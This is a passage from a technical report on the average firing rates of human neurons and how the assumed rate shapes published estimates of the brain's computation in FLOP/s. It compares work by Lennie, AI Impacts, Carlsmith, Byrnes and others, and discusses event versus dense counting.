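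Some earlier recordings had also suggested this. *Spatiotemporal network coding of physiological mossy fiber inputs* describes work by Henrik Jörntell and colleagues on cats whose cerebrum had been disconnected. Granule cells in these cats fired at rest, and they fired a barrage of spikes when the experimenters stimulated the body. Each cell also received inputs of a similar kind, whereas the classical theory requires cells that combine different kinds. Other researchers, however, have found mixed inputs in mice.

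*What Can We Learn from Synaptic Connectivity Maps about Cerebellar Internal Models?* suggests that anatomical, physiological and technical factors may reconcile sparse coding with imaging results that show dense activity. Spike timing could be one of these factors. Four of the seven walking-related cells that Powell and colleagues recorded fired in bursts of about 12 spikes, which lasted about 0.12 seconds and were about 1.9 seconds apart. Such a cell is bursting about 6% of the time, but if each burst leaves a calcium signal visible for half a second, the cell will look active about a quarter of the time.

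A small active fraction doesn't imply a low mean rate either. *Beyond synaptic plasticity*, a recent modelling paper, still supposes that perhaps 1% of granule cells are active at any time in circuits that are in use. In the bursts that Powell and colleagues recorded, cells fired about 100 spikes per second. If 1% of granule cells fired at that rate and the rest were silent, the mean would be 1 Hz, about six times Lennie's 0.16 Hz for the human neocortex.

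### Purkinje cells and cortical inhibitory cells

Purkinje cells fire continuously at tens of hertz. In their energy budget for the rat cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues used 50 Hz for the ordinary spikes of Purkinje cells. Humans have about 28 million of these cells, so at this rate they would produce 1.4 billion spikes per second, nearly half as many as the neocortex at 0.16 Hz.

These spikes probably cause few synaptic events compared with those in the neocortex. A Purkinje cell has an enormous number of synapses, but almost all are inputs. *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation* notes that in mice, about 100,000 granule cell axons cross each Purkinje cell's dendrites. Events at these synapses count towards the granule cells' total, not the Purkinje cell's, because granule cells send the spikes.

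Howarth and colleagues assume that about 90% of cells and synapses in the cortex are excitatory, meaning they push the receiving neuron towards firing. Most of the rest are inhibitory, and many inhibitory cells are fast-spiking. Martins and colleagues cite recordings from awake cats in which fast-spiking cells averaged 23.7 Hz and regular-spiking cells, which are mostly excitatory, averaged 9.4 Hz.

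Those absolute rates cannot be combined with Lennie's estimate. If a tenth of cortical neurons fired at 23.7 Hz, they alone would raise the cortical mean to 2.4 Hz, fifteen times Lennie's mean of 0.16 Hz. The ratio between the rates is more useful. If inhibitory cells fire 2.5 times as often as excitatory ones and make up 10% of cortical neurons, they produce about 22% of cortical spikes. With Lennie's mean, excitatory cells would average 0.14 Hz and inhibitory cells 0.35 Hz.

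### The synapse-weighted mean

The table below combines these counts and rates. The low case uses Lennie's cortical mean of 0.16 Hz and the granule cell rate from resting mice. The high case uses a cortical mean of 1 Hz and assumes that every granule cell fires at the rate found in walking mice. The 1,000 outgoing synapses per Purkinje cell is an assumed round number.

| Cell type | Cells | Outgoing synapses per cell | Low rate, Hz | Low events per second | High rate, Hz | High events per second |
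|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical excitatory, mostly pyramidal | 1.7e10 | 8,600 | 0.14 | 2.1e13 | 0.87 | 1.3e14 |
| Cortical inhibitory | 1.9e9 | 8,600 | 0.35 | 5.7e12 | 2.2 | 3.6e13 |
| Cerebellar granule | 6.9e10 | 485 | 0.12 | 4.0e12 | 5.3 | 1.8e14 |
| Purkinje | 2.8e7 | 1,000 (assumed) | 50 | 1.4e12 | 50 | 1.4e12 |
| All four | 8.8e10 | – | 0.16 (synapse-weighted) | 3.2e13 | 1.7 (synapse-weighted) | 3.4e14 |

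In the low case, the cortex produces 83% of the events and the cerebellum contributes little. In the high case, granule cells produce slightly more than half. They produce more than the cortex once they fire more than about five times as fast as the average cortical neuron, because the cortex has about five times as many synapses.

The plain average over neurons would be 0.14 Hz in the low case, close to the synapse-weighted mean. In the high case it would be 4.4 Hz, and multiplying that by the number of synapses would overestimate the number of synaptic events by a factor of 2.5.

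The assumption about Purkinje cells makes little difference unless each has far more than 1,000 outgoing synapses. With 10,000 each, they would add 1.4e13 events per second, about half as many as the neocortex in the low case but only 4% of the total in the high case. The larger uncertainty is the average firing rate of human granule cells over a day, which nobody has measured. With the cortex still at 0.16 Hz, raising the granule cell rate from 0.12 to 5.3 Hz would increase the synapse-weighted mean from 0.16 to about 1.0 Hz.

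### AI Impacts' extrapolation

AI Impacts tried to get from a cortical rate to a whole-brain rate without considering individual cell types. It assumed that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume multiplied by its firing rate. The energy needed for a spike grows with the surface area of the neuron's membrane, and AI Impacts expected that area to be roughly proportional to volume. This gives

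brain rate = cortical rate × cortex's share of volume ÷ cortex's share of energy.

AI Impacts assumed that the neocortex makes up 80% of the brain's volume and, following Lennie, uses 44% of its energy. With these figures, a cortical rate of 0.16 Hz implies a whole-brain average of 0.29 Hz, and a high cortical estimate of 1 Hz implies 1.82 Hz. AI Impacts calls the extrapolation very rough, but used it alongside the corrected animal recordings to reach its range of 0.1 to 2 Hz.

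The method gives an average weighted by volume, but the basic formula needs one weighted by synapses. The method also implies that the rest of the brain fires at 0.81 Hz, five times as fast as the neocortex, because it takes up 20% of the brain's volume but uses 56% of the energy.

This result comes from using two different definitions of the neocortex. The 80% comes from a volume of 1,006.5 cubic centimetres in a brain of 1,251.8, but Lennie calculated the 44% for only 475 grams of cortex, or about 475 cubic centimetres. The larger volume evidently includes the white matter, which consists mostly of axons. At 475 cubic centimetres, the neocortex is 38% of the brain's volume, and the extrapolated whole-brain averages fall to 0.14 and 0.86 Hz, slightly below the cortical rates instead of almost twice as high.

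Measurements of energy use also support this. BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, gives 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for neocortical grey matter and 21 for the whole brain. The shares AI Impacts used imply instead that the neocortex uses only about half as much energy per unit of volume as the brain on average.

Correcting the volume does not fix the assumption that energy use is proportional to firing rate. In Lennie's budget, spikes use only 13% of the neocortex's energy, so a tenfold increase in firing would only slightly more than double total energy use.

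In the cerebellum, energy use depends even less on firing rates. Howarth and colleagues calculated that doubling granule cell firing from 3 to 6 Hz would raise the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy by only 17%, and doubling Purkinje cell firing from 50 to 100 Hz would raise it by 8%. Maintaining resting potentials uses 54% of signalling energy there, compared with 20% in the cerebral cortex, largely because each of the many granule cells has a long, thin axon.

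Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the energy per granule cell spike. At 3 Hz a granule cell uses 1.32e8 ATP per second. Granule cells account for 67% of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy, so the cortex's total is 2.0e8 ATP per second for each granule cell. An extra three spikes per second add 17% of this, or about 1.1e7 ATP per spike, which is roughly a fortieth of what a rat cortical neuron uses per spike under the updated energy budget.

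If the figure is similar in humans, 69 billion granule cells firing at 5.3 Hz would use about 4e18 ATP per second for their spikes, only 3% of the brain's supply. The energy argument that tightly limits cortical firing rates therefore does little to limit granule cell rates.

In Herculano-Houzel's comparison of species, energy use follows the number of neurons rather than volume, in both the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex.

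The range of 0.1 to 2 Hz is still plausible. AI Impacts also argues more simply that the cortical rate is a reasonable proxy for the whole brain's rate because the neocortex has a large share of the brain's synapses. This argument is stronger than the extrapolation, especially if that share is as high as 83%. The table's synapse-weighted means of 0.16 and 1.7 Hz are within the range, but they do not independently confirm it because they rely on similar cortical rates. If the human neocortex averaged 3 Hz, which the energy supply allows only on very generous assumptions, it alone would contribute 2.5 Hz to the synapse-weighted mean.

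### Martins and colleagues' sum over regions

Martins and colleagues estimated how much data a network of microscopic robots would have to handle to monitor a living brain, with one robot at every synapse. They divided neurons into regular-spiking, bursting and fast-spiking cells and assigned them average rates of 7.5, 30 and 50 Hz, respectively. For each brain region, they calculated a mean rate from the proportions of the three types and multiplied it by the number of synapses in that region. Adding the regions gave 4.31e15 synaptic events per second. They estimated that the brain has 2.42e14 synapses, so the average rate is about 18 Hz per synapse.

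This has the same structure as the exact sum, except that it assumes all cell types within a region have the same number of synapses. It uses the direct count of 164 trillion cortical synapses, so the high total comes from the firing rates.

Bursting cells have the largest effect on the cortical mean, contributing 12.9 of its 18.5 Hz. Martins and colleagues assumed that 43% of cortical neurons are of this type, the top of a published range of 4% to 43%. If 4% were bursting cells and the other 39% were regular-spiking, the mean would be 9.7 Hz. For the frontal lobe, they assumed 5% bursting cells, which gives a mean of 8.6 Hz.

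The rates of 30 and 50 Hz describe cells that receive suitable stimulation. The paper cites recordings from awake cats that gave 15.0 Hz for bursting cells and 23.7 Hz for fast-spiking cells. Using these rates, and 9.4 Hz for regular-spiking cells, lowers the cortical mean from 18.5 to 12.2 Hz. If the share of bursting cells is also set to 4%, the mean is still about 10 Hz, because almost all the cells are then regular-spiking.

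By Lennie's figures, even 10 Hz is far above what the brain's energy supply could sustain. Martins and colleagues' cortical rate is hard to accept as an average even if Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike is several times too high.

Martins and colleagues also applied the cortical mix of cell types to the cerebellum, which gave 6.3e14 events per second. Granule cells make up nearly all cerebellar neurons, and at the rates measured in mice they would produce 4e12 events per second at rest and 1.8e14 during walking. For many of the remaining regions, Martins and colleagues multiplied the volume by the density of neurons in the neocortex. This is partly why their estimate for the rest of the brain is 4.2 billion neurons, six times the 0.7 billion in the count they quote. These regions add another 6.5e14 events per second.

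A high total is less of a problem for their purpose, since a monitoring system needs enough capacity for busy periods. They describe the total as the maximum number of events the system would have to detect. They also note that it roughly agrees with several earlier estimates, including those by Merkle and Seitz. But Merkle's corresponding estimate assumed about 10 impulses per second at each synapse, and one of Seitz's assumed 200 spikes per neuron per second, so the agreement is not evidence that an average of 18 Hz is realistic.

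## What the assumed rate does to the total

Most published estimates of the brain's operations per second assume a firing rate well above what the human cortex seems able to sustain, and few offer evidence for that rate. The effect of a lower rate on the total depends on what else a computer would have to calculate. With some models of the neuron, the firing rate hardly matters.

### Published estimates

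Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synaptic operations per second, and cited a neuroscience textbook in support. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average rate of 100 Hz and 5 bits per signal. He gave the result as 1e17 operations per second, although the inputs multiply to 2.5e17. He cited no source for the 100 Hz, but in a note he equated it with simulating the brain in steps of 10 milliseconds, so it seems to be as much a choice of time resolution as a claim about how often neurons fire.

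Carlsmith quotes several more estimates. Carver Mead (1990) assumed 1e16 synapses, each receiving about ten pulses per second, but gave a total of 1e16, a tenth of the product of those two numbers. Robert Freitas (1996) also used 10 Hz, but with 1e13 synapses. Rahul Sarpeshkar used 7.5 Hz in 1997, the midpoint of a 5 to 10 Hz range for the cortex, and 5 Hz in 2010. Max Tegmark (2017) rounded every input to a power of ten, which made the rate one per second, and warned of "many poorly understood complications".

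Ray Kurzweil (1999) assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection. In a later book he used a "reset time" of 5 milliseconds, which also gives 200 per second. This is a maximum, because it assumes that a connection starts again as soon as it has recovered. Some neurons can fire even faster. In slices of human cortex, one type of inhibitory cell reached 338 Hz on average when researchers stimulated it as strongly as they could. But the brain doesn't have enough energy for all its neurons to average such rates.

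Lower rates have become more common since 2020. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 Hz. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, prefers 0.1 Hz over 1 Hz as the average across synapses. Of the 2025 estimates, *More than MACs* uses 0.7 Hz, while *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* still uses the maximum rate.

The last three columns of the table change only the rate and keep each estimate's other inputs.

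| Estimate | Synapses | Rate, Hz | Operations per event | Published total per second | At 0.1 Hz | At 1 Hz | At 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 1e16 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 (inputs give 1e17) | 1e15 | 1e16 | 1e17 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 1e13 | 10 | 1 bit | 1e14 bits | 1e12 | 1e13 | 1e14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 2.4e14 | 7.5 | 1 | 1.8e15 | 2.4e13 | 2.4e14 | 2.4e15 |
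| Bostrom, 1998 | 5e14 | 100 | 5 bits | 1e17 (inputs give 2.5e17) | 2.5e14 | 2.5e15 | 2.5e16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4e14 | 5 | 50 | 6e16 | 1.2e15 | 1.2e16 | 1.2e17 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1e14–1e15 | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 1e13–1e17 | 1e13–1e16 | 1e14–1e17 | 1e15–1e18 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 1e14 | 0.1–1 | 1 | 1e14 (upper bound) | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1e15 |
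| *More than MACs*, 2025 | 1e14–1e15 | 0.7 | 1 | 7e13–7e14 | 1e13–1e14 | 1e14–1e15 | 1e15–1e16 |

The eight estimates from 1989 to 2017 still differ widely when they all use the same firing rate. Their own inputs give totals from 1e14 to 2.5e17, a factor of 2,500. At 1 Hz the totals range from 1e13 to 1.2e16, a factor of 1,200, because the estimates also use different numbers of synapses and operations per event. Using 1 Hz throughout lowers their geometric mean from about 1e16 to about 7e14. All the estimates except Tegmark's originally used 5 Hz or more, so if the true rate is below 1 Hz, they share an error that averaging their totals would not remove.

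Bostrom's inputs give 4e14 operations per second at Lennie's 0.16 Hz, 250 times less than the 1e17 he published. Using 1e17, he estimated that supercomputers would match the brain in 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months and in 2024 if it doubled every 18. A factor of 250 is about eight doublings, so the lower rate would have made these dates 8 and 12 years earlier. Bostrom did say that the true value might be much lower than 1e17, but he attributed this to redundancy, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

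### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude. The number of synapses accounts for one, the firing rate for one, and the FLOPs per event for two.

Carlsmith starts from AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 Hz and gives most weight to the evidence from the brain's energy supply. He lowers the top of the range to 1 Hz, partly because Lennie regarded 0.94 Hz as an overestimate and partly because his own estimate is only to the nearest order of magnitude. The neuroscientists he consulted tended to use higher values, with Anthony Zador using 1 Hz and Konrad Kording about 10 Hz. Carlsmith considers 10 Hz possible, although Lennie's estimate would then have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. A rate of 10 Hz would raise the top of Carlsmith's range for the total to 1e18 FLOP/s. His upper limit of 1 Hz looks slightly too low for an average over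 all synapses, since a cortex at that rate and busy granule cells in the cerebellum would together give an average of 1.7 Hz.

Byrnes thinks the upper figure for synapses, 1e15, is too high. He traces it to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and to a calculation that rounds several inputs up. The calculation also assumes that all neurons have as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. His view fits the direct counts, which support a few hundred trillion synapses at most. Using 1e14 alone would remove one of the four orders of magnitude.

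The range of 1 to 100 FLOPs per event is harder to narrow. Carlsmith chose 100 to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs for the synaptic current, with a margin for anything else that might matter, such as the randomness of neurotransmitter release. Carlsmith expects this randomness to add little, because drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes few FLOPs, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it is an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

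These FLOPs can also be less precise than standard ones, which use 32-bit numbers. One study that Carlsmith cites estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and another source puts the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. Bostrom's 5 bits per signal would then fit into a single operation, and his inputs at 0.16 Hz would give 8e13 operations per second instead of 4e14.

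The firing rate matters more when an estimate only counts synaptic events. AI Impacts estimates 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 events per second, a range that spans a factor of 36. This corresponds to 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses and a rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz, so the rate contributes a factor of 20 and the number of synapses contributes a factor of less than 2.

### How the uncertainties combine

If the number of synapses, the rate and the FLOPs per event are independent, Carlsmith's full range is wider than their individual ranges justify. The total reaches 1e17 only when all three are at their highest values, which is unlikely.

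Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so independent uncertainties are easiest to combine on a log scale. Suppose that each range is a 90% interval, meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of being inside it, and that each quantity is log-normally distributed. If the ranges are w₁, w₂ and w₃ orders of magnitude wide, the 90% interval for the total has a width of

√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

For Carlsmith's ranges, the combined interval is √(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.4, orders of magnitude wide. It is centred on 1e15 FLOP/s and runs from about 6e13 to 1.7e16, a factor of 280 instead of 10,000. The shape of the distributions matters little here. If every value within each range were equally likely on a log scale, the factor would be about 200.

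Because the formula squares the widths, the widest range dominates. With the other two ranges unchanged, the assumed range for the rate has the following effect:

| Range for the mean rate | Width, orders of magnitude | 90% interval for the total spans a factor of | Rate's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0 | 170 | 0% |
| 0.1–1 Hz | 1 | 280 | 17% |
| 0.1–10 Hz | 2 | 1,000 | 44% |
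| 0.1–200 Hz | 3.3 | 9,700 | 69% |

For someone who takes the published rates at face value, the rate is therefore the main source of uncertainty. Once the evidence has narrowed it to 0.1 to 1 Hz, measuring the rate better would help much less. Knowing it exactly would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 280 to a factor of 170, whereas knowing the FLOPs per event exactly would reduce it to a factor of 26.

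The number of synapses and the firing rate are not independent, because the energy supply limits how high both can be at once. This dependence narrows the interval slightly. If their logarithms have a correlation of −0.5, the factor falls from 280 to 170, the same reduction as knowing the exact rate would give.

### Deciding when a neuron fires

A computer imitating the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. Simulations usually do this at fixed intervals, often every millisecond, whether or not the neuron fires. A large simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), for example, updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

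Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the neurons' share of the computation to be negligible because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each neuron. But with a mean rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz and time steps of 1 millisecond, the computer updates each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 times for every spike, which roughly cancels the ratio of synapses to neurons.

Let S be the number of synapses, r the mean rate, c the FLOPs per synaptic event, N the number of neurons and m the FLOP/s needed to update one neuron. Then

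total FLOP/s = S × r × c + N × m.

Only the first term depends on the firing rate. The table uses 1e14 synapses, 1e11 neurons, 1 FLOP per event and three neuron models that Carlsmith considers. The simplest applies a threshold to the sum of its inputs, as many artificial neural networks do, and repeats this every 10 milliseconds. The Izhikevich model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model simulates the ion channels in the membrane.

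| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total at 0.1 Hz | Total at 1 Hz | Total at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 100 | 2.0e13 | 1.1e14 | 1.0e15 |
| Izhikevich | 13,000 | 1.3e15 | 1.4e15 | 2.3e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200,000 | 1.2e17 | 1.2e17 | 1.2e17 |

If each event needs 1 FLOP, increasing the mean rate from 0.1 to 10 Hz raises the total by a factor of 50 with the simplest model, but by a factor of only 1.8 with the Izhikevich model and by less than 1% with Hodgkin–Huxley. With the Izhikevich model, the neurons need more computation than the synapses at any mean rate below 13 Hz. Carlsmith regards this model as a decent default and Hodgkin–Huxley as probably more than the task requires. If each event needs 100 FLOPs, the rate matters much more, and the same increase raises the total with the Izhikevich model from 2.3e15 to 1.0e17 FLOP/s.

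The computer may not have to update every neuron at every step. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that it could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all the spikes the neuron would have sent. In his 2010 estimate, Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOPs for each spike, the number needed to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for 1 millisecond, and apparently none while the neuron is silent. At 1 Hz, 1e11 neurons would then need 1.2e14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what continuous updating would take. The computation for neurons also becomes proportional to the firing rate. The relevant average is then the plain mean over neurons, because each spike adds the same number of FLOPs however many synapses it reaches.

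Dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate. Simple models add up all of a neuron's inputs in one step, but parts of a real dendrite can combine nearby inputs in more complicated ways before passing on the result. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second. In an average millisecond, a simple model needs one addition and perhaps 10 FLOPs to determine whether the neuron fires. If 100 sections of dendrite each need another 10 FLOPs per millisecond, the requirement rises from 11 to about 1,011 FLOPs, and only the one addition depends on how many spikes arrive.

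A study by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) suggests an even higher figure. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron. The network that succeeded had seven layers, though a single hidden layer was enough once they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model. Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, or 2e21 for the whole brain. None of the disputed firing rates would noticeably change a total that large. Carlsmith does not treat the study as strong evidence for such a high total, because a smaller network might do as well and the brain may not need such exact predictions.

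Dendrites can also produce spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from dendrites in living animals and found about five times as many spikes there as in the cell bodies during deep sleep, and about ten times as many during exploration. If a computer had to calculate each dendritic spike, the firing rate measured at the cell body would be too low for that part of the calculation.

### Slow processes in synapses

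Synapses also change between spikes. The current from a spike takes milliseconds to fade, and some of the chemical processes that determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens last for seconds or longer. A computer that updated 1e14 synapses every millisecond would make 1e17 updates per second, regardless of the firing rate.

The computer can skip many of these updates. If a quantity only decays exponentially between spikes, the computer can store its last value and calculate the current one when the next spike arrives. The amount of computation is then proportional to the firing rate. This works less well when a synapse's state also depends on the receiving neuron's changing voltage, or on chemicals that act on many cells at once.

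The slowest changes require little computation however they are calculated. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of the small outgrowths on dendrites that carry synapses disappeared over two weeks, and as many new ones formed. If 5% of 1e14 human synapses were replaced in that time, about 4 million would be replaced per second. Even at a million FLOPs each, this would total 4e12 FLOP/s, less than half of the lowest value in Carlsmith's range.

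Faster forms of learning could take more computation. A common type of learning rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The gradient methods used to train artificial networks roughly double the computation of a network that does not learn. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per event for learning, the same as for transmitting the signal, and calls this one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. Setting the allowance per event assumes that the computation for learning scales with the number of spikes. If a rule needed even one FLOP per synapse every millisecond, learning alone would take at least 1e17 FLOP/s.

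### One operation per synapse per second, or a thousand

Byrnes's upper bound of 1e14 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses is 1 FLOP per synapse per second. David Dalrymple (davidad), a researcher whom Carlsmith also consulted, puts the figure at about 1,000, which gives 1e17 FLOP/s for the same number of synapses.

The mean firing rate cannot account for a gap of this size. Even at 10 Hz, 1 FLOP per event gives only 10 FLOPs per synapse per second. Reaching 1,000 at a realistic rate requires many more operations per event, or operations when no spike arrives. Kurzweil's 2005 upper estimate uses 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post instead assumed 1,000 updates per second for each connection, regardless of the firing rate. With 68 billion neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron, he got 6.8e16 operations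 per second.

Byrnes thinks even 1 FLOP per event is too high. He points to a model in which the synapses and dendritic spikes of a cortical neuron do little more than logical ANDs and ORs, each of which takes a computer far less than one FLOP. He also objects to copying the brain synapse by synapse. A laptop does vastly less work when it multiplies two numbers directly than when it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He suspects that programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could save a factor of perhaps 100 in the same way, though he says he is giving this number without justification. In reply to the engineer, he suggested that a program might replace a group of about 100 connected cortical neurons with code that does the same job.

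In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, about a thousand times faster. But ordinary 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s could already play the games well enough with less exact software.

The example supports Byrnes's case against simulating every molecule or ion channel. It gives weaker support for going below 1 FLOP per event, because even the less exact software needed a computer about eight times as fast as the console. The programmers also knew what the console's parts were supposed to do, which neuroscientists do not yet know about most of the brain. Byrnes's upper bound seems defensible if synapses do little between spikes and simple neuron models are good enough, but neither condition has been established.

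The estimate is proportional to the assumed firing rate only if Byrnes's method of counting is roughly right. His method gives 1e14 FLOP/s at a mean rate of 1 Hz and 1e13 FLOP/s at 0.1 Hz. If every synapse needs an update each millisecond, the firing rate doesn't affect the estimate.

### Methods that use no firing rate

Some estimates that seem to avoid the firing rate still depend on it, or on an equally doubtful assumption. AI Impacts converts its count of synaptic events into FLOP/s using the ratio between communication and arithmetic in a few existing computers, so its result of about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s is as sensitive to the firing rate as the count is. Merkle's calculation from energy does not use a rate, but it requires the distance a nerve impulse travels between synapses. He assumed one synapse per millimetre, reasoning that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds,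 during which a signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres and crosses at most 100 synapses. This measures the distance between successive neurons in a chain, but a single axon branches and contacts many neurons. Lennie's average human neuron has 175 synapses per millimetre of axon. The rough agreement between Merkle's energy-based 2e15 and his rate-based 1e16 is therefore weak evidence for either.

Two other methods avoid the rate entirely. Merkle also scaled up from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He assumed that each of its million output cells requires 100 additions 100 times per second, or 1e10 additions per second in all, and that the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger, which gives 1e12 to 1e14 operations per second. Hans Moravec reached 1e14 in a similar way. These figures are too low if cortical neurons do more than retinal ones, or if the retina does more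 than Merkle assumed. Some recent network models of retinal cells use at least 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, where he allowed 10,000. An upper limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this amount, as in the argument that Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) describes, gives about 7e21 erasures per second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives 1.6e22 because it uses a lower energy per bit. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 1e22 FLOP/s, but it probably does far less, since a single cortical spike releases 1e10 to 1e11 times kT. The lowest retina estimate and the thermodynamic limit are almost ten orders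 of magnitude apart, which is too wide a range to show whether an estimate based on 0.1 Hz or 200 Hz is closer to the truth.

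## Whether silent neurons and synapses should be counted

The standard formula counts operations only when a spike arrives at a synapse, a convention this report calls event counting. Dense counting instead includes operations for every synapse at every time step, because a computer imitating the brain might process them all whether or not a spike had arrived. The two totals can differ by a factor of 1,000 or more for the same brain at the same firing rate.

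### A factor of 1,000 from the same brain

Take 1e14 synapses, a mean rate of 0.1 Hz and one operation per event or update. Event counting gives 1e14 × 0.1, or 1e13 operations per second. A computer that updates every synapse in steps of 10 milliseconds makes 100 updates per synapse per second, which comes to 1e16. In general,

dense count ÷ event count = 1 ÷ (mean rate × length of one time step).

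| Mean rate | Event count | Dense count, 10-millisecond steps | Dense count, 1-millisecond steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 1e13 | 1e16 | 1e17 |
| 1 Hz | 1e14 | 1e16 | 1e17 |
| 10 Hz | 1e15 | 1e16 | 1e17 |

Better recordings could change the size of the gap, for example by showing that the mean rate is 1 Hz rather than 0.1 Hz, but they could not show which convention is right. That depends on what a computer has to do at a synapse when no spike arrives.

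The convention matters most for the quietest neurons. Suppose a tenth of neurons fire at 5 Hz, the rest fire at 0.05 Hz, and all have the same number of synapses. The quieter neurons then cause 8% of synaptic events but account for 90% of the dense count.

Some published estimates are dense counts, which include every synapse at every time step, even when it is silent. Carlsmith lists one by Fiala from 2007 in which 1e14 synapses are updated every 10 milliseconds. Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second and Bostrom's 100 Hz also make more sense as update rates than as firing rates. Carlsmith counts events instead, which he calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption", and acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on it. Counting every 1-millisecond time step for his 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would give a starting point of 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, and various experts do count time steps by default.

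### The case for event counting

When no spike arrives, most synapses add nothing to the receiving neuron's voltage, so a computer has nothing to calculate for them. Event-driven chips send a message along a connection only when the unit at its start fires, so they do no arithmetic for silent connections. Ordinary processors waste time multiplying by zero, but Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem more than a feature of how the brain performs tasks. That seems right for his purpose, which is to find an amount of computation that would be enough, because operations that never change the result cannot be necessary.

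Counting events still has to allow for the current that lingers after a spike. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone is unsure whether a model needs the exact shape of this current or has to recompute it each time. If the model recomputes it every millisecond for the 20 milliseconds that Sarpeshkar assumes the response lasts, 1e14 synapses receiving spikes at 0.1 Hz need 2e14 updates per second. That is 20 times as many as one update per event would require, but 500 times fewer than updating every synapse every millisecond.

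If a learning rule depends on the firing times of both neurons at a synapse, the computer may have to update the synapse when the receiving neuron fires as well as when a spike arrives. If both neurons fire at the same rate, this doubles the number of updates.

Some signals do not depend on spikes. Certain neurons, including some in the early stages of the sensory systems, release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage. Electrical synapses, where ions flow directly from one cell to another, can also pass current between spikes. One expert suggested to Carlsmith that a model could update electrical synapses at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, 1e10 of them would need as many updates as 1e14 ordinary synapses at 0.1 Hz. Carlsmith expects them to add little, mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role in processing information as minor.

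### Information carried by silence

The absence of a spike can also carry information. If a neuron fires whenever a face comes into view, its silence is evidence that no face is there. For a neuron that fires in 1% of time bins, the most information that a bin can carry on average is

−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits.

A bin with a spike carries 6.6 bits because spikes are rare, and a silent bin carries only 0.014 bits. But silent bins are 99 times as common, so they supply about 18% of the total information.

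A neuron that fires in 1% of 10-millisecond bins has a rate of 1 Hz and can convey at most about 8 bits per second. At 0.1 Hz, the maximum is about 1.1 bits per second. Both figures assume that the bins are independent and that none of the variation is noise, so real neurons probably convey less. Dense counting, which includes an operation for every bin whether or not a spike arrives, would count 100 operations per second at each synapse, even when the incoming signal carries at most about one bit per second.

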